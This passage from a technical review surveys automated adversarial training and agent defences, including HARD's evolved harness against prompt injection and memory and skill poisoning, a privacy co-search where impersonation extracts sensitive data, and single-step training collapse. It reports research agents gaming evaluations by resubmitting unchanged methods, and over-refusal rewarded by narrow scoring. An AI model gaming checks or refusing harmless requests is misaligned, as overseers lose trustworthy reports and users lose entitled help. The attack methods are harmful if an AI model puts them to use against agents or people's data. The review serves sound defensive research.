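The gradual increases matter because training often collapsed when half of each batch was attacked from the start. Rawat and colleagues set the schedule's rules from their own observations, not by search, so that the pipeline would run on a new dataset without manual tuning.

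On CIFAR-10, the whole pipeline took about two days and reached 46.4% robust accuracy. An earlier search that included robustness in its objective took about 14 days and reached 46.3%. However, the pipeline's clean accuracy was lower, at 82.8% compared with 93.2% for the earlier search.

Rawat and colleagues ran the pipeline on 11 image datasets and nine text datasets, with varied results. On SVHN, robust accuracy rose from 0.7% to 58.6% and clean accuracy barely changed. On STL-10, also a set of photographs, robust accuracy rose from 0.5% to 31.1%, but clean accuracy fell from 84.2% to 57.0%. On a set of food photographs, robust accuracy reached only 6.2%. The text attacks changed embeddings rather than words, so the text results may not hold for real text.

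### A2 builds an attack for each picture

The settings of the training attack don't have to stay the same for every picture. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *A2*, designed an automated attacker that chooses them during training. It consists of a chain of cells, each of which makes one attack step. A cell has two choices to make:

- **The operation.** The seven options are FGSM, a version that uses the gradient's actual values instead of only their signs, versions of both with momentum, two kinds of random noise, and doing nothing.
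- **The step size.** The five options range from a set maximum $\eta$ down to one ten-thousandth of it.

Familiar attacks are special cases. Using FGSM in every cell gives PGD, while using random noise, then FGSM, then nothing in the remaining cells gives random-start FGSM. Ten cells allow $7^{10}$, or about 282 million, possible sequences, so trying them all for each picture is impractical.

A2 instead learns to score the options. Each cell takes the current gradient $g$ with respect to the picture and multiplies it by a learned matrix $W$ to get a short list of numbers. Each operation $o$ has its own learned list $w_o$, and its score and probability are

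$$e_o=(gW)\cdot w_o,\qquad \Pr(o)=\frac{\exp(e_o)}{\sum_{o'}\exp(e_{o'})}.$$

Suppose FGSM scores 2, doing nothing scores 1 and the other five operations score 0. The cell then draws one operation at random, with probability 49% for FGSM, 18% for doing nothing and about 7% for each of the others. For the step size, it instead takes a weighted average of the options. If the maximum is 8 brightness levels and the cell gives equal weight to 8 and 0.8, the step is 4.4.

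After each update of the model's weights, the defender adjusts the attacker's learned parameters in the direction that increases the model's loss. A random draw has no gradient, so Xu and colleagues use a smooth approximation of the draw. The attacker is trained only to find the most damaging perturbation within an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255.

The resulting attacks are slightly stronger than PGD. One robust CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 60.22% under ten-step PGD, 59.67% under ten-step A2 and 59.64% under 20-step PGD. Choosing the steps well therefore lowered accuracy about as much as doubling their number. A2 also adds little training time. When Xu and colleagues trained a wide network with AWP, which perturbs the network's weights as well as the pictures, an epoch took 970 seconds with A2 and 920 seconds without it.

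### LAS-AT learns which attacks are useful

The strongest attack may not be the best one to train on. *LAS-AT* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a second network, the strategy network, which takes each picture as input and chooses settings for a PGD attack on it. It chooses a limit on the change to each pixel from 3 to 15 brightness levels, a step size from 1 to 6 levels, and between 3 and 15 steps. Using only whole numbers gives 1,014 combinations. The limit can be larger or smaller than the 8 levels used in testing.

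To score a choice, the defender attacks the picture, makes a trial update of the target model on the result, and calculates

$$R=L_{\text{attack}}-2L'_{\text{PGD}}-4L'_{\text{clean}}.$$

$L_{\text{attack}}$ is the target model's loss on the attacked picture before the trial update. $L'_{\text{PGD}}$ and $L'_{\text{clean}}$ are its losses after the update, under a standard ten-step PGD attack and on the unaltered picture. Suppose a moderate attack gives losses of 2.0, 1.3 and 0.5, for a score of −2.6, and a stronger attack gives 2.4, 1.4 and 0.7, for a score of −3.2. The moderate attack scores higher because the model's losses are lower after training on it.

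The number of steps and the other choices have no gradient, so the strategy network learns by REINFORCE, which tries choices at random and makes those with high scores more likely in future. Early in training the network used limits across the whole range, and later it mostly chose large ones. Earlier researchers had designed similar easy-to-hard schedules by hand, but LAS-AT did better in Jia and colleagues' comparison.

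A control experiment by Jia and colleagues supports the idea that choosing settings per picture helps. With AWP on an 18-layer network, using 15 attack steps instead of 10 for every picture raised AutoAttack accuracy only from 49.44% to 49.62%. Raising the perturbation limit to 15 for every picture lowered AutoAttack accuracy to 47.03% and clean accuracy from 80.72% to 66.73%. LAS-AT, which chooses settings per picture, reached 50.77% AutoAttack accuracy and 83.03% clean accuracy.

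LAS-AT takes more time than A2. On the 18-layer network, PGD training took 261 minutes and LAS-AT took 365, about 40% longer. Most of the extra time comes from the longer attacks, because the strategy network updates only once for every 40 updates of the target network.

### How much the learned attacks gain

Both teams used AutoAttack to test wide CIFAR-10 networks of the same size. TRADES, one of the base methods, penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and attacked images.

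| Base method | Xu and colleagues: without → with A2 | Jia and colleagues: without → with LAS-AT |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.04% → 48.36% | 51.69% → 53.58% |
| TRADES | 53.08% → 55.03% | 53.40% → 54.15% |
| AWP | 54.04% → 54.86% | 53.90% → 55.52% |

The gains are consistent, ranging from 0.75 to 1.95 points. With AWP, both methods also raised clean accuracy by about two points. However, the two PGD baselines differ by 4.65 points, more than either method gains. Jia and colleagues' baseline uses early stopping, which probably explains much of the difference. PGD training with A2 did worse than Jia and colleagues' PGD training without a learned attack.

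Xu and colleagues' results on a smaller network also show how much early stopping matters. With plain PGD training on CIFAR-10, 20-step PGD accuracy was 44.44% at the last epoch and 52.79% at the best one. Adding A2 raised each figure by less than 0.2 points. A2 helped more on SVHN, where it added 3.4 points at the best epoch. A defender should therefore check that training stops at the right time before adding a learned attacker.

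In the A2 comparison, the PGD baseline's clean and FGSM accuracies, 87.30% and 56.10%, exactly match those that Mądry and colleagues published for their own network, but its PGD accuracy is much higher than theirs. The row may combine results from different networks, so the apparent loss of clean accuracy with A2, from 87.30% to 84.54%, is doubtful.

LAS-AT's advantage may shrink at larger scale. On a much larger CIFAR-10 network, Jia and colleagues reached 57.61% under AutoAttack, only 0.4 points above the best earlier result without extra data. On ImageNet, LAS-AT improved PGD training from 15.23% to 16.56%.

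### Searched data augmentation

A defender can also search for better data augmentation, which means training on copies of pictures altered in ways that aren't attacks, such as crops and mirror images. These alterations can reduce robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test pictures falls as training continues.

Hand-chosen augmentation is already a strong baseline. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) combined it with averaged model weights and reached 60.07% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. That was 2.93 points above the previous best without external data, a larger gain than either A2 or LAS-AT achieved in the table above.

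Li, Qiu and Spratling (2023) introduced *AROID*, a method that learns which alterations suit each picture and updates its policy as the model trains, so the defender doesn't have to run a separate search before training. They give the search time as 9 hours, compared with 412 for IDBH, an earlier augmentation method, and 5,000 for AutoAugment, a search designed for ordinary training. They report that standard adversarial training with AROID beat several more elaborate methods in both clean and robust accuracy.

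### Putting several attack families in the objective

Most of these searches choose among many options but measure success against only one kind of change to the picture:

| Search | What it chooses | What it optimises | Attack families in the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duesterwald and colleagues | Attack limit, share of attacked pictures | PGD accuracy, with a cap on lost clean accuracy | One ($\ell_\infty$) |
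| Mendes and colleagues | Nine training settings | Average of clean and PGD error | One ($\ell_\infty$) |
| Zimmer and Karame | Four ordinary training settings | Robustness to transfer and query attackers | One (norm-bounded) |
| Rawat and colleagues | Architecture | Clean accuracy, with $\ell_\infty$ training afterwards | None in the search |
| A2 | Operation and step size for each attack step | The model's loss under attack | One ($\ell_\infty$) |
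| LAS-AT | Limit, step size and number of steps | Loss under attack, then robustness and clean performance after a trial update | One ($\ell_\infty$) |

A2's seven operations all search the same $\ell_\infty$ region, as did the five attacks in Liu and Jin's architecture search.

*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) does include several families of attack. Its method, Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS), fine-tunes a robust model against 21 attacks. These include $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks, a perceptual attack, and others that imitate effects such as snow, fog and elastic warping. Each batch uses only one attack, as in Croce and Hein's quick fine-tuning.

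CAS treats the choice of attack as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler deciding which slot machine to play. The gambler must balance using the machine that has paid best so far against trying others that might pay more. The reward $R_v$ for attack $v$ has two parts:

- **Progress against the attack itself.** This is how quickly the logarithm of the loss has fallen over the attack's recent batches. The logarithm makes attacks with large and small losses comparable.
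- **Effect on the other attacks.** When the loss under another attack changes between two of its batches, CAS divides the credit or blame among the attacks used in between, in proportion to how often it used them.

Suppose the loss under elastic warping falls from 2.0 to 1.5, and the batches between the two measurements used $\ell_1$ six times and fog four times. The logarithm of 2.0/1.5 is 0.29, so with equal importance weights $\ell_1$ gets a credit of 0.17 and fog gets 0.12. This is a rough estimate, because fog may have caused the whole improvement or slowed it down.

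CAS then gives each attack a selection score:

$$\tilde R_v=\exp(\alpha R_v)+\sqrt{\frac{2\log N}{N_v}}.$$

Here $N_v$ is the number of times CAS has chosen attack $v$, $N$ is the total for all attacks, and $\alpha$ sets the influence of the reward. The second term favours attacks that CAS has rarely chosen. After 100 choices, it is 1.52 for an attack chosen four times and 0.61 for one chosen 25 times. If both attacks have zero reward, their scores are 2.52 and 1.61. With equal importance weights, CAS is then about 1.6 times as likely to choose the less-chosen attack next.

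Croce and Hein's rule chooses attacks by their current error, so an attack that the model can't learn to resist keeps taking up many batches. CAS instead favours attacks on which training is making progress and attacks that, when trained on, also improve robustness to others. The second criterion matters because, in a preliminary test, fine-tuning on most of the snow-like and warping attacks reduced robustness to norm-bounded ones.

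Wang and colleagues report that CAS gives better overall robustness than random sampling and Croce and Hein's method, and takes little computation. The same 21 attacks appear in training and testing, so these results measure how well CAS balances known attacks. The defender also has to list the attacks and can give some more weight than others, so an important part of the threat model depends on human judgement.

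## Language-model agents that write and revise defences

The searches described so far choose from options that a person listed in advance. A language model can instead read the record of a successful attack, identify what went wrong and write a new rule to stop it. Most of this work protects agents, which are language models with tools for reading files, sending emails or running commands. The systems that write these defences mostly change the rules and instructions around a fixed model. This avoids retraining instead of speeding it up, and a defender can do it without access to the model's weights. But the agent has to read any added instructions every time it runs.

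### HARD rewrites the software around the model

Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, introduced HARD, which automatically edits an agent's harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. At each step $t$ of a task, the agent works as follows:

$$c_t=\phi(\tau_t,\rho),\qquad y_t\sim M(c_t),\qquad a_t=\psi(y_t,\tau_t,\rho).$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the history of the task so far, and $\rho$ is the agent's stored memory and installed skills. The function $\phi$ assembles the text $c_t$ that the model $M$ reads. The function $\psi$ turns the model's output $y_t$ into an action $a_t$, or blocks it. HARD does not change $M$ but edits two components around it, a policy and a gate. The policy is a set of security instructions that $\phi$ adds to $c_t$. The gate is a list of patterns, and $\psi$ blocks any tool call that matches one.

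The defender repeats these steps:

1. Run the agent on a set of training tasks under attack, and have a judge model score the outcomes.
2. Collect the runs in which the attack succeeded.
3. Have a language model, the router, assign each failed run to the policy or the gate. It chooses the gate only if a pattern could catch the dangerous action without blocking much normal work.
4. Have a language model revise each component, reading up to eight of its failures at a time. It can merge or broaden the policy's instructions, but it only adds rules to the gate.
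5. Put the new harness in place and run the tasks again.

For one attack type, five rounds on 51 training tasks take 255 agent runs, plus calls to the router and the revising model.

Two test cases show why HARD has both components. In one, the attacker asked the agent to run a command that reveals ways to take over a computer, and described the request as a security audit. The policy had an exception for authorised audits, so the agent complied, but after one round the gate had a rule that blocked the command. In the other case, the attacker asked for a software package that would steal passwords. The new policy led the agent to refuse. The gate's rule missed the package because it looked for two suspicious terms on the same line, and the package had them on different lines.

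### Results on four types of attack

Ruan and colleagues tested four types of attack. Direct prompt injection comes in the user's request itself, and indirect prompt injection in material that the agent reads. Memory poisoning plants false information in the agent's stored memory, and skill poisoning hides malicious instructions or code in an add-on. There were also two adaptive attacks, described below. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on tasks kept out of HARD's training:

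| Attack | No defence | Best handcrafted defence | HARD, gate only | HARD, policy only | HARD, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 66.3% | 36.1% | 53.0% | 16.9% | 12.1% |
| Indirect injection | 20.5% | 19.2% | 19.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Memory poisoning | 63.9% | 36.5% | 30.8% | 32.7% | 13.9% |
| Skill poisoning | 60.5% | 39.5% | 45.7% | 12.3% | 7.4% |
| Adaptive, rewritten prompt | 36.1% | 30.1% | 32.5% | 27.7% | 26.5% |
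| Adaptive, spread over many turns | 30.9% | 24.1% | 26.5% | 4.8% | 12.1% |

These figures come from the paper's main results table. The paper's text reports different figures for the combined defence against the first four attacks: 15.4%, 1.0%, 6.7% and 10.2%. Those are consistent with averages over four runs, while most of the table's figures correspond to whole numbers of tasks, as they would in a single run. The combined defence does much better than the handcrafted ones in both sets, but the two results for memory poisoning differ by a factor of two.

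Ruan and colleagues evolved a separate defence for each attack type, so the results in the last column come from different defences. They report no test of a single defence against all four types, though a real agent may face them all.

The comparison with handcrafted defences also gives HARD an advantage, because its rules came from failures on other tasks in the same collection, whereas the handcrafted defences are general-purpose add-ons. The same judge model also selects the failures during training and scores the final test, so rules that exploit its mistakes would appear to work in both.

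### Attacks that change or unfold over time

In the first adaptive attack, an attacking model keeps the same harmful goal but repeatedly rewrites its prompt, using the agent's responses and the judge's feedback. The test then uses the strongest prompt the attacking model found. The combined defence let through 26.5% of these attacks and the best handcrafted defence let through 30.1%, a difference of only three of the 83 test tasks.

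The second adaptive attack splits the harmful goal into a series of requests that each look reasonable. HARD's advantage was much larger here, particularly with the policy alone. But Ruan and colleagues seem to have trained the defence on other tasks under this attack, so the 4.8% measures protection on new tasks, not against an unfamiliar attack.

The undefended agent resisted both adaptive attacks better than ordinary direct injection. This is odd, because an adaptive attacker could always use the ordinary attack and so should succeed at least as often on the same tasks. Either the tasks were different or the adaptive attackers were weak.

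The gate adapted poorly to the multi-turn attack. Over five rounds it grew from no rules to 97, and attack success on the training tasks fell from 36.6% to 23.2%. On the test tasks, attack success fell only from 28.9% to 26.5%, a difference of two tasks. The new rules mostly matched attacks that HARD had already encountered.

The gate may have weakened the policy. In one test, the attacker assembled a forbidden command from harmless-looking pieces over several turns, and none of the combined defence's 18 gate rules matched it. The policy-only version had learned a general instruction about disguised commands and refused. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the combined version lacked this instruction because the router had sent many failures to the gate, leaving fewer for the policy to learn from.

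### Blocking the attack and the user's task

An agent could block every attack by refusing everything, so Ruan and colleagues also measured how fully it completed the user's task during an attack. With the combined defence, this score rose from 57.8% to 85.9% under memory poisoning and from 49.3% to 95.1% under skill poisoning. Under indirect injection, it fell from 24.2% to 17.8% with the combined defence and to 6.7% with the policy alone. Some of the protection against indirect injection may therefore come from the agent abandoning the task.

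The model that revises the defence can make a large difference. Ruan and colleagues tried four of them against memory poisoning:

| Revising model | Attack success | Task completion under attack | Task completion without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 57.8% | 88.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 13.9% | 85.9% | 94.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.7% | 85.3% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 13.5% | 74.1% | 96.4% |
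| GPT-5.5 | 20.3% | 7.2% | 94.9% |

With GPT-5.5's defence, the agent did almost none of the user's work when an attack was present, yet it blocked fewer attacks than with the other three defences. The last column does not show this loss of usefulness under attack. A defender who measured only attack success and ordinary usefulness would have accepted a defence that lets an attacker stop the agent's work.

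### Searching for attacks and defences in turn

Whereas HARD revises only the defence, Zhang and Yang (2025) alternated between improving the attack and the defence in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*. In their simulations, one agent holds sensitive information about a person, and another tries to extract it through conversation. The search changes only the two agents' written instructions. It develops separate attacks for five scenarios but a single defence for all of them.

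They measure leaks by how early they happen. If there are $K$ sensitive items and the defending agent reveals item $i$ in its action number $l_i$, the leak velocity is

$$s=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(1-\frac{\log l_i}{\log(l_i+1)}\right).$$

An item revealed in the first action scores 1, one revealed in the third scores about 0.21, and one that never leaks scores 0. If an agent reveals one item in its first action and another in its third, the leak velocity is about 0.60, or 60%.

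Zhang and Yang searched for attacks by running 30 versions of the instructions in parallel. In each of ten steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro read the conversations that leaked the most and rewrote the instructions. Whenever the search found a new best attack, it copied the successful conversations to all 30 parallel searches. Each step also included ten extra runs to check the best version, which brought the total to 400 simulations per scenario and 2,000 for all five. The search for a defence took only 300. Attacks needed a wider search because effective ones are rare and depend on the scenario.

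The average leak velocity rose and fell as each side improved:

| Attack | Defence | Leak velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Ask directly | General privacy instructions | 3.4% |
| Claim consent and urgency | General privacy instructions | 76.0% |
| Claim consent and urgency | Confirm consent with the person | 2.5% |
| Impersonate the person | Confirm consent with the person | 42.2% |
| Impersonate the person | Verify identity at every step | 7.1% |

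Leakage under the second defence was only 2.5% until a new attack search raised it to 42.2%. The final 7.1% likewise measures leakage under attacks developed against the previous defence. Zhang and Yang then searched for attacks on the final defence and found it hard to increase leakage further, but their main results don't include a figure for this search. In a separate test, replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with weaker models produced less effective attacks, so a stronger model could find more effective ones.

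The search helped. When Zhang and Yang asked leading language models to write a comprehensive defence without searching, the result was substantially more vulnerable. A second search produced a defence with a leak velocity of 6.6% against the same impersonation attack, so the 7.1% wasn't just luck. The final defence also worked in 100 new scenarios, where the strongest adapted version of the impersonation attack had a leak velocity of 4.9% against it and 32.4% against the second defence.

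The defence transferred less reliably to other models. Against impersonation, replacing the second defence with the final one reduced the leak velocity from 17.1% to 2.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 6.8% to zero for GPT-4.1. The leak velocity barely changed for the small GPT-4.1-nano (17.1% to 16.1%) and rose slightly for Qwen3-32B (9.4% to 11.6%). Zhang and Yang think weaker models struggle to follow such detailed instructions.

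### Agents that design new training

Language-model agents can also design training methods that change a model's weights, as adversarial training does. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. Two of these, jailbreaks and prompt injection, involve attacks.

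Five agents work on each problem for up to 48 hours and share their results. Each agent reads earlier research, proposes a method and writes it up before seeing any results. If a monitoring model approves the code, the agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The agents can't use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model. A separate program then scores the trained model on several benchmarks by the share of the remaining gap that it closes:

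$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}.$$

If the untrained model scores 0.6 and the trained one scores 0.8, the method has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across benchmarks, which penalises uneven progress. Closing 50% of the gap on one benchmark and 8% on another gives a mean of 20%, and making no progress on one of them gives zero, regardless of the other.

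Anthropic, which develops Claude, reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap across the ten problems. They also beat the untrained models on benchmarks the agents had never seen, which were an unfamiliar family of attacks for jailbreaks and a test involving tool use for prompt injection. In a further test, another model invented new prompt-injection scenarios and rated the worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. The average rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1.

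This breadth seems to depend on using several benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues scored one team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where the training made the model worse. Jailbreak teams that worked on one benchmark also made almost no average progress on others. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research can produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Without the other tests, researchers could easily have made such an error by treating the 70.9% as evidence of a broad defence.

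Narrow scoring also rewards excessive refusal. On one jailbreak benchmark, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. In the most extreme cases, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

Even the accepted methods may considerably reduce the model's general ability. For both jailbreaks and prompt injection, the best method lowered the model's instruction-following score by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points. The method still passed the check on general ability because the test was too small to rule out chance as the cause of a drop that size.

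Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to propose each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven problems the researchers chose. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each automated result was the best of about 150 attempts. Choosing the highest of so many noisy scores makes the winner look somewhat better than it is.

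Some agents exploited this noise deliberately. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. One of these reruns reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the cheating attempts became a reported result.

Earlier, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) took a similar approach in *A3*, building an agent that fine-tunes language models to correct safety failures with little human help. They report that it reduced sycophancy, political bias and failures on one type of jailbreak.

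## Does cheaper training give the same protection?

On CIFAR-10, the best single-step methods now come within about half a percentage point of PGD training in less than half the time. But single-step training can fail suddenly, and some methods that do well on CIFAR-10 give almost no protection on other datasets.

### What a collapse looks like

The failure is catastrophic overfitting, which produced the 0.00% results in Wong and colleagues' experiments. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, give an example from random-start FGSM on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 16/255 instead of the usual 8/255. The table compares the saved copy of the network that did best under ten-step PGD with the network at the end of training:

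| Test | Best saved copy | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 54.69% | 80.80% |
| FGSM | 34.31% | 76.62% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 26.01% | 0.00% |
| AutoAttack | 12.63% | 0.00% |

A defender who tracked only clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM would think the run had gone very well. Accuracy under FGSM can overtake clean accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, *SORA* reports that a network trained with plain FGSM correctly classified 36.6% of unaltered pictures and 88.2% of those attacked with FGSM.

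The collapse is also fast. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and logged its accuracy under ten-step PGD once per epoch. Accuracy fell from 45% to 0.5% between two consecutive entries. Pan then repeated the run, saving the weights every 25 batches, and found that the fall took about 75 batches, or a fifth of an epoch.

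The defender has to run a multi-step attack during training to notice this collapse in time. Running ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images after each epoch adds only about a tenth to the number of passes in a single-step run. A weaker check can mislead. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% as Pan's network collapsed.

### Why one step misses the worst point

A single FGSM step finds the worst point only if the loss keeps rising all the way to the edge of the allowed region. It does so when the loss is locally linear, meaning close to a straight line over that distance.

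Suppose that the loss after a change of $a$ brightness levels in FGSM's direction is

$$L(a)=0.5+0.4a-0.05a^2.$$

The loss rises from 0.5 to a peak of 1.3 at $a=4$, then falls back to 0.5 at $a=8$. With a limit of 8, FGSM jumps over the peak and returns a picture that is no harder than the original. PGD with steps of 2 would climb to the peak and turn back when the slope changed sign. Training only on the picture at $a=8$ does not correct the network's weakness at $a=4$, and the training loss can keep falling while the peak grows.

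*SORA* found this pattern in a collapsed network trained at 8/255. Its accuracy under FGSM fell sharply when the attack moved pixels by 2/255, but was high at 6/255. The network had learned to resist changes of particular sizes.

### GradAlign, N-FGSM and LIET

GradAlign, which *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* introduced, tries to keep the loss locally linear. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

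$$\lambda\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_xL(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\eta$ is a random perturbation and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The cosine is 1 when the gradients at the two points have the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, gradients of (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96, so the penalty is only $0.04\lambda$, while gradients of (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at right angles, so the penalty is $\lambda$. Because the penalty depends on gradients, the defender has to differentiate them again, which makes GradAlign slow.

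N-FGSM keeps to two passes per weight update and changes only the noise. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) describes it as using stronger noise than random-start FGSM and leaving out the clipping. Suppose the limit is 8 brightness levels, the noise ranges up to 16 and the step is 8. A component that starts at +13 ends at +21 or +5, whereas clipping would cut +21 to +8. The perturbations therefore vary in size and often exceed the limit, and with these settings they are longer on average than those of plain FGSM. This is hard to reconcile with the argument described earlier that a random start helps by making perturbations shorter.

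LIET addresses a different weakness. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. A network that learned to use this information could classify attacked pictures without recognising what they show, which might explain how accuracy reached 88.2% under attack. Pan and Yao (2026), who developed LIET with two colleagues, say in *FastAT Benchmark* that it removes label information during training.

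You and Lee leave the attack alone and change the loss. If $z$ is the network's list of scores for the clean picture and $z'$ the list for the attacked one, then

$$L(z')\le L(z)+(z'-z)\cdot\nabla L(z)+\tfrac14\|z'-z\|_2^2.$$

This bound holds because the curvature of the cross-entropy loss, as a function of the scores, is never more than one half. The defender trains on the right-hand side, which penalises movement in the scores as well as errors. The researchers You and Lee report that this makes existing single-step methods significantly more robust. However, the bound applies only to the perturbation that the attack found, so it doesn't limit the loss at the worst point if a single step misses it.

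### Curvature, weight drift and backdoors

Three papers from 2026 offer different explanations of the collapse.

*SORA* attributes it to curvature in the loss combined with a fixed step size, and adapts the step instead. In the example above, the slope is 0.4 at the start and −0.4 after a step of 8. If the slope changes steadily, it reaches zero, and the loss its peak, at

$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha}{1-v},\qquad v=\frac{\text{slope after the step}}{\text{slope before the step}}.$$

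Here $\alpha$ is the step length. With $\alpha=8$ and $v=-1$, the formula correctly puts the peak at 4. The second slope needs almost no extra computation, since the weight update already runs a backward pass on the attacked picture. In practice the method replaces $\alpha$ with a constant of 0.02 (about five brightness levels) and averages $v$ over recent batches. It caps the resulting step at twice the limit and applies it to the next batch, drawing each component's step at random between zero and the capped value.

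On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, removing the adaptive step cut accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%. Removing the random draw changed accuracy by only 0.2 points. So the results support the curvature argument better than the paper's other claim, that varied step sizes are crucial.

Pan looks at where the weights go. Along with the current weights $w$, he kept a running average, updated after every batch:

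$$\bar w\leftarrow0.9995\,\bar w+0.0005\,w.$$

Pan then tested networks at points on the straight line from the average to the collapsed weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the whole line, while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by between 69% and 77% of its starting value. He concludes that the training loss barely pulls the weights back, so they can drift out of the robust region by chance.

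His remedy is to reset the weights to their average when accuracy under PGD on held-out pictures drops more than eight points below its best. A new single-step method had collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs, but none of the four collapsed once he added resets. In one run, the eight-point threshold led to 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack, while a ten-point threshold delayed the reset by one epoch. By then the average had deteriorated too, and the run ended at 7.94%.

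Resetting doesn't prevent plain FGSM from collapsing, as the averaged weights eventually follow the current weights into collapse. Pan attributes this to a steady bias in the drift. But he used plain FGSM to measure the path between the averaged and collapsed weights, so random drift doesn't fully explain the collapse he studied most closely.

Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a network by adding a small pattern, called a trigger, to training pictures. They argue that FGSM perturbations contain a weak trigger for each class, and that the network develops a separate pathway to recognise it. To test this, they kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and penalised new ones for resembling it. With this penalty, random-start FGSM finished with 14.76% accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255, instead of zero. They also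 found that collapsed networks contain some weights far from the average size for their layer. Penalising these outliers prevented the collapse in all three runs.

### Where the explanations conflict

Explanations of the collapse differ most over whether it lowers the training loss. In the backdoor account it does, because the network finds an easier way to classify the attacked pictures. But Pan found that the loss was no lower after the collapse.

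Part of this difference may come from label smoothing, which Pan used and which trains the network to be less than fully confident in the right answer. With ten classes and his setting, the loss can't fall below about 1.44, and a network that gives every class equal probability has a loss of 2.30. If the loss is about 1.9, a change of 7.5% is a sixth of that range, so it isn't negligible.

The papers also disagree about where the damage is. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the outlying weights form the separate pathway. When Pan restored the groups of weights that had changed most, accuracy under PGD rose from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse, so he concludes that the damage is spread through the network. These experiments used different limits and different versions of FGSM, so they may have examined different failures.

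The evidence for the trigger explanation can also be interpreted differently. Zhao and colleagues could tell perturbations for different classes apart in a stable network, but after the collapse the classes overlapped completely. If the network were inferring the label from the perturbations, one would expect the classes to be easier to tell apart after the collapse. Zhao and colleagues reply that the trigger is only a small part of each perturbation. Their penalty might also work by making perturbations more varied, which would fit the curvature explanation equally well.

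*SORA* uses one step size for every picture, on the grounds that the collapse affects all of them. Pan instead saw the collapse spread, reaching some pictures before others. Of the pictures on which the network had resisted attacks, about 16% failed at least 100 batches before the median picture, and those closest to the decision boundary tended to fail first.

The curvature and drift explanations could still both be right, since curvature describes the loss around each picture while drift describes the path of the weights. Both papers found that gradient directions stop agreeing before robust accuracy falls, about 50 batches earlier in one and 200 to 300 in the other. A defender could use this as a warning whichever explanation is correct.

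### The FastAT Benchmark

New single-step methods are hard to compare because their papers use different networks and training schedules, so Pan and Yao reimplemented more than twenty methods in one codebase. They used one 18-layer architecture per dataset, 100 epochs, no extra data and three random seeds. From each run, they kept the checkpoint that performed best against a ten-step PGD attack on held-out images.

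The table gives a selection of the results, all for an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. Clean accuracy and time are for CIFAR-10, and the last three columns give accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Training | Unaltered | Time | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, averaged weights | 82.36% | 7,027 s | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |
| PGD, no averaging | 85.35% | 6,954 s | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
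| NuAT | 80.98% | 2,937 s | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% |
| LIET | 80.68% | 2,605 s | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 5,612 s | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 1,941 s | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| Free | 75.20% | 1,979 s | 44.34% | 21.76% | 13.51% |
| FGSM, random start | 77.66% | 1,902 s | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| ELLE | 77.78% | 2,943 s | 32.46% | 21.21% | 18.81% |

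LIET came within half a point of PGD with averaged weights on all three datasets, and on CIFAR-10 it took 37% of the time. N-FGSM took 28% of the time and scored 2.7 points lower. GradAlign saved little time on CIFAR-10, and on Tiny-ImageNet it took longer than PGD training.

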